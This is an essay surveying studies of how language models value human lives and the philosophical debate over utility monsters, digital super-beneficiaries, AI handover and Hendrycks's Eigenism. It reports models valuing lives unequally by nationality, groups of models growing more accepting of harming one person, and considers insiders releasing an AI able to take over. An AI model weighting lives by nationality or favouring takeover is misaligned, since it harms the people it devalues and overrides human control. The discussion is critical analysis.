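Chatbots usually have to weigh human lives in the course of writing something, since people seldom ask them to rank lives directly. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task changes the judgement. They gave five models the same pairs of options in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a neutral version with no task. The models, which ranged from a small version of Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, could reason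 briefly before choosing, and made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which had a more interesting culture or was more democratic. For one of the Llama models, they also measured the effect of rewording the question and of changing how much randomness went into its answers. Rewording made a statistically significant difference in 10 per cent of tests, changing the randomness in 5 per cent, and changing the context in 37 per cent. This helps to explain why the original study's results passed so many checks, since most of the checks changed the wording or layout and none gave the model a different task.

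Compared with their average across the contexts, all five models ranked richer countries higher in the neutral version and poorer countries higher in the video script. Researchers who ask these questions without any task may therefore find a bias that is weaker or reversed in ordinary use.

A second experiment repeated the utility calculation in different contexts for 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and a nuclear war. The average correlation between contexts was 0.96, so the broad order hardly changed, and saving a life still ranked above receiving money. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and outcomes about human life were among the least stable.

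Trhlik and colleagues measured how much exchange rates changed between contexts. They set the utility of "no change" at 0 and divided each outcome's utility by every other's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, on average over the five models. Individual models ranged from 1.69 for the smallest Llama to 3.68 for Claude. When they compared lives with large sums of money, the ratio varied by a factor of 1.89.

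The median of 2.47 doesn't show that the gap between Nigerians and Americans persists, because it isn't comparable with Mazeika's 20. It covers every kind of pair, including elephants and cash, and it is a ratio of utilities rather than a number of lives. If b is 6 for one group and 3 for another, the ratio of utilities for saving one person is 2, but with a = 1 the method in *Utility Engineering* would give an exchange rate of 20 lives to one.

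Still, some rankings changed a lot between tasks. In school essays, Claude ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues don't claim to know whether the task alters a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user expects. A human ghostwriter would also express different opinions in a newspaper and on Reddit. Either way, a company that wants to know how its product will treat people has to test it on the tasks it will perform.

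### Promising a model what it prefers

Someone who really wants an outcome will usually make some effort to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such effort in seven models. They first collected the models' choices about religions, nationalities, animal species and political policies, and fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The rankings were coherent enough to predict 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

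Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. It was told that its work was entered in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

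| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

These figures exclude ties. The result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from chance, even with 8,400 pairs. The other results show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve a model's work compared with no stated outcome. Neither wider gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays made a difference.

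Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings are not desires of the kind that motivate people or animals. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o would go out of its way to save a Nigerian at the expense of twenty Americans. But a biased model can still do harm without such desires if people keep asking it to make decisions. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations. Such advice seems closer to the original worry than the quality of an essay. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

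### Groups of models that sacrifice one person

A model may also answer differently in a group. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model first rated on its own, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to harm someone for a greater benefit to others. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds and rated the harm again.

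In personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge dilemma, the groups were more accepting than models working alone. Their odds of giving a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high. All six models became more accepting in groups, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a trolley with a switch.

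Human groups shift in a similar way, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. The models varied more. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when that gave the best result, but groups of Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some actions with the worst overall results. Keshmirian and colleagues call the general change a "utilitarian boost", but a utilitarian would reject those actions, so Llama's change looks more like reduced restraint. If a hospital tested one model and then installed three that confer with each other, the group might be more willing to harm a patient for the benefit of others than the test had suggested.

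### Whether a rate of exactly one would be enough

None of these dilemmas depends on valuing one nationality above another. A group that would push the man off the footbridge can value his life as much as each of the other five, so valuing lives equally does not by itself protect the individual.

Utilitarians have the simplest objection to GPT-4o's rates. A rescuer who valued one Nigerian life as much as 20 American ones would save one Nigerian over nineteen Americans, and eighteen more people would die. Parfit's priority view, which gives more weight to helping people who are worse off, might justify ranking Nigeria, Pakistan and India at the top and the United Kingdom and the United States at the bottom, as the model did. But it can't explain why the model valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, when Japanese people live longer on average. Nationality is also a poor guide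 to how badly off a particular patient is.

*Utility Engineering* proposes to correct such values by retraining. The researchers used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, then trained a small Llama model to copy the assembly's preferences. This raised the Llama model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73 to 91 per cent on new questions. They based the citizens' profiles on American census data, so simulated Americans would decide how much the model should value a Nigerian life. If most of them put Americans first, the retrained model would too. Anyone who thinks that people of all nationalities matter equally should build that principle into the model directly, whatever an assembly prefers.

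A rate can simply be an observer's description of how someone chooses, though other critics may feel that any rate, even one to one, is degrading because it gives people something like Kant's price. A lifeboat crew that always heads for the larger group behaves as if each life counted for one, even if nobody aboard has compared the value of two people. The crew may grieve for those it leaves behind, so it need not regard them as fungible. To avoid having a rate, it would have to ignore numbers, as the philosopher John Taurek did when he argued for tossing a coin between saving one stranger and saving five. In Mazeika's curve, a would then be 0, and nobody could calculate a rate. But half the time, the crew would save one person and let five die, which most people find harder to accept than counting.

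Forcing a choice is a fault in an experiment if the model could have declined without making anyone worse off. But an ambulance service with one ambulance and two equally urgent calls can't answer "No preference". Software that treats the callers as equals still needs a way to choose between them, and a coin toss or the order of the calls would be fairer than a tie-break it happened to learn in training.

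An exchange rate of exactly one between lives would satisfy people who object only to the inequality. It would also give Harris much of what he wanted for disabled patients, if it applied to them as well as to nationalities. It wouldn't help the man on the footbridge, because five lives would still outweigh his. Protecting him requires a rule against killing him to save others, which adjusting the rate can't provide. An equal rate also wouldn't help Jones in the transmitter room, whose pain is weighed against other people's enjoyment rather than against other lives.

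The attitude objection is hard to apply to GPT-4o. If its preferences are like those of the models Zhou and Ackerman tested, it may have no wish to see anyone saved, and so no contempt for the Americans it ranks last. The objection would still apply to hospital managers who used its rankings to decide which patients to treat.

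## Proposals to give the future to happier machines

A utilitarian counts every life equally but gives food, money or electricity to whoever will get the most welfare from it. Among human beings this usually favours the poor, because a meal does more for someone who is hungry than for someone who has just eaten. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that, however much it already has, gains more welfare from anything it takes than other people lose by giving it up. Total welfare is then highest when the monster gets everything.

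The monster needs to gain only slightly more than anyone else to take everything. Suppose a village has 100 sacks of grain, and each villager would get 10 units of welfare from her first sack and less from any more. If the monster gets 11 units from every sack, a utilitarian would give it all the grain and the villagers would starve. Parfit's priority view could prevent this by counting the welfare from each villager's first sack double, but only until the monster's gain per sack rose above 20.

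Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. He thought a very large population could have the same effect, since nothing limits how many lives there might be.

### Why digital minds could be super-beneficiaries

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that AI could create beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. They call such a being a "super-beneficiary" because "monster" might be insulting. The rest of their argument depends on the assumption that suitably designed software could be conscious, or could have interests that matter morally for some other reason. Nobody knows whether this is true.

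Copying software is quick and cheap, so a few digital minds could become billions as fast as someone could build the computers. They would need no housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people. Faster thinking takes more hardware, so it wouldn't necessarily reduce the resources needed for each year of experience, but it would let one individual keep benefiting from more wealth, as Nozick's utility monster does.

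Designers could also make digital minds happier than evolution made us. Human pleasures fade with repetition. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that our worst pains evolved to be more intense than our best pleasures because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal gains it nearly as much. A designer wouldn't have to copy this imbalance.

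Digital minds might have more welfare than humans even if, as the omission objection holds, a good life contains more than pleasure. If welfare means getting what one wants, a designer could build minds that want only something easy, such as for there to be at least fourteen stars. If welfare includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, that may rule out the fourteen-star minds, but other digital minds might still have more of these goods than humans do.

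### A ten-thousandth for humanity

According to Shulman and Bostrom, simple utilitarianism implies that once super-beneficiaries exist, we should give them everything and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. They don't recommend this. They compare three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They favour making the third outcome more likely and the other two less likely.

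If digital minds made the world a million times richer, humans could keep 0.01 per cent of its wealth and still have a hundred times what humanity has now. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human point of view, this could be at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything. The same split would give a utilitarian 99.99 per cent of the best possible total wellbeing.

However, the human share might still seem large to her in absolute terms. If all the resources could support ten thousand trillion happy minds, reserving 0.01 per cent for humans would mean a trillion fewer. She still has good reason to accept the compromise while others can stop her, because a certain 99.99 per cent is better than a 99 per cent chance of everything and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But this reason disappears once nobody can stop her. Shulman and Bostrom recognise this problem and say the harder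 task is to prevent either side from overriding the other's interests later.

Ordinary democratic principles could make this worse. If every digital mind received the same basic income as a person, the payment might have to fall below what a person needs to survive. If each had a vote, they could soon outvote humans on taxes and property. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could copy themselves at will. We would probably restrict copying or make copies share their creator's vote, so it may be fair to apply similar rules to machines.

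They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humans. This could keep the compromise stable, though they aren't sure it is right to design someone's preferences to secure their consent. A programmer has to give a machine some preferences, so designing them is less objectionable than genetically engineering an obedient child.

### The argument of "Suicidal Compassion"

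In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and worked on *Utility Engineering*, attacked this way of thinking in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). His target is total utilitarianism, the version that adds up everyone's welfare rather than averaging it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Utilitarians are impartial, so they give no extra weight to human welfare because it is human.
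2. If AI systems are sentient, their welfare counts in the same way.
3. AI systems could become far more numerous than people, and could get more pleasure from each watt of power.
4. The most efficient way to raise total welfare would then be to spend all resources on them, even if people had to go without.

Hendrycks concludes that utilitarianism could recommend replacing humanity with AI. The first two steps of his argument follow from utilitarianism. The third is a prediction, and he grants that nobody has proved AI systems feel anything. The last step also requires people and machines to compete for the same resources. If they do, and if nothing else about human survival raises total utility, the conclusion follows. Shulman and Bostrom had already drawn the same conclusion from simple utilitarianism.

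Hendrycks is less fair about Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. He says that they stop short of explicitly giving everything to super-beneficiaries, but that offering humans a small share still shows utilitarians' priorities. The offer shows what a strict utilitarian would choose if she had to pick one side. But Shulman and Bostrom wanted to make that choice less likely, and Hendrycks fears one of the two outcomes they hoped to avoid.

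### What people at AI companies might do

The essay also makes the empirical claim that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to bring about a future full of happy machines. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names want humanity to die out. He worries about how they would choose between guaranteeing human survival and preserving the chance of an enormous total of happiness. For example, if the public voted to keep people in control, utilitarians inside a company might still release an AI that could take over, because they trusted its values more than the voters'.

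No one has handed the future to happier machines, so the evidence is about what people believe. The AI researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and make the universe better. This is one person's estimate, not a survey, and someone who expects AI to be morally better than us need not be a utilitarian.

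Hendrycks also points out that many people who shape the values of AI systems have roots in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. This shows that they have met utilitarian arguments, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with a dangerous AI. Commenters on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread about the essay, replied that the movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction. If so, barring its members from AI development would also remove many of the people trying hardest to prevent what Hendrycks fears.

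He quotes two writers who favour giving AI more control, but neither quotation is about replacing people. The utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human dictator.

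There is better evidence that some people in the industry accept AI rule. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an unnamed employee of a large AI company says he sees no alternative once superintelligence arrives, though it isn't his preferred outcome and he is more afraid of everyone dying. Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports such a handover, according to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Connor Williams, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had rejected the idea a week earlier. Williams doubts him because of Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. A chief executive has reason to deny an unpopular view, but that doesn't show that he holds it.

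Someone can also support a handover to AI without accepting human extinction. She might want AI to govern because she expects it to look after people better than politicians do. She may be badly wrong, and people might lose any say over their own future, but she isn't trading their lives for a larger total of happiness. The evidence gives us reason to ask AI companies who would make such decisions, but it doesn't show that utilitarians inside them would risk human survival.

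### Those who would maximise intelligence

Some people want machines to succeed humanity for reasons that have little to do with welfare. Critch estimates that another 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks calls such people accelerationists and says they want to maximise intelligence, complexity or energy use. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the effective accelerationism movement, has argued that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe shouldn't stay attached to the human form.

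The omission objection is much stronger here, because intelligence and energy use are not good in themselves for anyone. A galaxy of computers that solved problems but felt nothing could score as highly on these measures as one full of happy minds. A utilitarian would value the unfeeling computers only for what they did for beings that could benefit. GDP has a similar fault, but it at least records what people are willing to pay for.

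Accelerationists also often appeal to natural selection, arguing that the more intelligent successor will eventually win. Even if they are right, that doesn't make the result good, just as the spread of a disease doesn't show that it deserves to spread. The computer scientist Rich Sutton makes a more explicitly moral argument. He said that human extinction would be acceptable if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. But he then needs to explain what makes a universe good, and it isn't obvious that more intelligence does.

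In an October 2026 post, Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", comparing people to the small program that starts a computer. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers thought he wanted machines to replace us. That is a natural reading, although Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

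Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of these movements, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term also hides another view. Many people who don't want AI to replace us, Torres says, still want posthumans to take over from our biological species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves. This view is closer to the posthumanism that Leo XIV criticises in his encyclical. It also matters for welfare, because Shulman and Bostrom think that people who uploaded their minds to computers might gain some of the same advantages as digital minds. If so, the first super-beneficiary could be someone who is already alive.

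### Eigenism

Many people who oppose replacement do so simply because they are partial to human beings. *Why I am not a successionist* compares this preference to refusing to let anyone kill your family members to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. Hendrycks has tried to turn this kind of partiality into a theory.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that each of us should weight other beings' welfare by how closely they are connected to us:

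S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Each w is a being's welfare, and each c is its connectedness to the one choosing. An egoist sets c to 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it to the same value for everyone. Hendrycks treats a person as a pattern of information that includes their memories, values and relationships. Other people carry parts of that pattern too. He suggests measuring connectedness by how much of the chooser's pattern each being carries, with the credit for any piece divided equally among all who carry it.

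Suppose a woman's pattern has ten equal pieces. She alone carries four, she and her husband share another four, and everyone in their town of 100 carries the last two. She gets full credit for the first four, half for the next four and a hundredth for the last two, which gives her a connectedness of 0.602. Her husband's is 0.202 and that of each of the other 98 people in town is 0.002, so the total for the town is 1.

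Hendrycks also gives rough estimates for a typical person in today's world. The last column divides each estimate by the one for a foreign stranger, which shows how many strangers would together count as much if everyone had the same welfare at stake.

| | Connectedness | Equivalent foreign strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.577 | about 900 billion |
| Spouse | 0.093 | about 150 billion |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 | about 110 billion |
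| Best friend | 0.020 | about 32 billion |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | about 6 billion |
| Stranger from the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 12 |
| Foreign stranger | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 |

These estimates include about 7.8 billion foreign strangers. By the formula alone, someone who could save either her AI companion or all of those strangers should save the companion, which is an odd result for a theory meant to protect humanity from AI. The 12 to 1 rate between strangers is also in the same range as the rates between nationalities that Hendrycks and his colleagues found in GPT-4o and called biases.

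Hendrycks says the numbers are only illustrative. He adds that everyone has strong reasons not to harm strangers, because we all depend on a society in which people cooperate. But these reasons are weaker for someone who could get away with the harm, and strangers would be better off if their own welfare counted for more.

Adelstein attacks the theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He argues that similarity has no moral importance, so sharing my favourite colour can't give someone a slightly stronger claim to my help. Hendrycks could answer that such common traits add almost nothing to a person's claim, because their weight is divided among the millions of people who share them. A second objection, about copies, is harder to answer. If Bob is being tortured, the theory implies that making a million identical copies of him and torturing them too would be hardly any worse,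 because the copies would divide Bob's connectedness between them.

Adelstein also makes a version of the attitude objection. On Hendrycks's view, caring for your child is enlarged self-interest, because the child carries part of your pattern. Adelstein thinks you should help your children for their own sake. He adds that if a stranger's child were more like you than your own child is, the theory would imply that you should save the stranger's child. Hendrycks's estimates rely heavily on shared time and history, which makes such a case unlikely. But a parent who has just adopted a baby has little history with her, and few people think she is less that parent's child as a result.

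The theory doesn't reliably rule out the utility monster either. Hendrycks argues that the mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a blissful AI, because the mayor has a duty to the city's own pattern and the machine has no connection to it. He also shows that adding any number of barely happy strangers would lower a community's score, because they would take some of the credit that belongs to happier people.

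But super-beneficiaries would be happier than the people they joined, so the same calculation favours them. Suppose they carry only 1 per cent of the community's pattern, such as its language, and their welfare is 1,000 where people's is 1. A world that contains only the community scores 1, while a world that contains only super-beneficiaries scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. With a connection of 1 per cent, the calculation favours them whenever they are more than 100 times as happy as people. An optional version of the theory, in which extra welfare counts for less the happier a being already is, would require them to be far happier than that.

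Hendrycks also has hopes for what he calls identity engineering. If an AI system shared years of private history with one person, it would lose part of itself if that person died, so it would have its own reason to protect her. Systems with different companions might then defend humanity together. Judging by the table, this seems to rely heavily on cooperation between the systems, since each would care enormously about one household and hardly at all about the rest of the world.

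### Slavery and moral uncertainty

One commenter in the forum thread objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too. Shulman and Bostrom similarly warn that people once defended racial oppression by claiming special privileges for their own group. This is a good reason not to dismiss the interests of a sentient AI just because it is an AI. But slave owners objected to losing what they had taken from others, whereas people who object to replacement would be its victims. The comparison would be much closer if sentient machines already worked for us without rights.

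Other replies are practical. The same commenter pointed out that a utilitarian may want humans to stay in control because AI systems might have no welfare, or might suffer. Another argued that anyone who wants a flourishing superintelligence must first solve the alignment problem, since a misaligned one would pursue its own arbitrary goals rather than anybody's welfare. A utilitarian today should probably treat these as strong reasons against a hasty handover, but they would lose their force if researchers learned to build reliably happy machines.

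Uncertainty about morality itself may last longer, but it doesn't automatically protect people. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in a theory that assigns a value of 1 to keeping all resources for humans and 0 to giving them all to machines. She gives the other 10 per cent to a theory that values the two options at 1 and 1,000. Giving the resources to machines then has 100 times the expected value of keeping them, so she will choose it if she maximises expected value, even though she thinks it is probably wrong. Shulman and Bostrom mention this possibility but find it more plausible that an uncertain person should set some resources aside for existing humans. To reach that answer, she has to compromise between the theories, as if they were parties to a bargain, instead of maximising expected value.

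### Whether caring about individuals prevents replacement

Utilitarians can also reply, as Chappell does, that people aren't interchangeable receptacles for welfare. On that view, wiping out humanity would be a terrible loss even if happier machines followed. But a large enough gain can still outweigh that loss, and the gains here could be enormous.

The philosopher Jan Narveson took a stricter view, writing that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If he is right, we would have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, because leaving a machine unbuilt deprives no one. We would also have a duty not to create them if doing so harmed people who are alive now. The argument for replacing humanity with machines that don't exist yet would therefore fail.

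But a strict version of Narveson's view also gives us no reason to protect the people who will be alive in two centuries from climate change. Climate policies affect who meets whom and therefore which children people have, so few of those people would have existed under different policies, and few could say that ours made them worse off. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict version for this reason, and might prefer a weaker one that gives existing people extra weight. Under that version, though, enough happy machines could still outweigh us.

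Even the strict view protects humans only until someone builds the machines, because the machines then exist and their welfare counts as ours does. Shulman and Bostrom say that the complications about possible people then "drop away". Under this view, a company may not create super-beneficiaries at humanity's expense, but if it does so anyway, humans have no special claim to what they have left. The benefits to an existing digital mind that wants to run a thousand times faster would also count.

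Scanlon's way of counting people without adding up their welfare may not help either. Suppose there is enough energy to keep one woman alive for a month or ten digital minds running for a year, and whoever goes without it will die. This is like the case of the strangers on two rocks. Each of the ten has at least as strong a reason to want to live as she does, and there are more of them, so they could apparently object if the energy went to her.

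She could answer that the energy is hers. If she had a right to it like Grey's right to keep his organ, that right would hold no matter how many machines wanted her share or how happy it would make them. The right would have to cover enough energy, food and land for her to live on, and she would need it before there were enough machines to decide the matter by vote.
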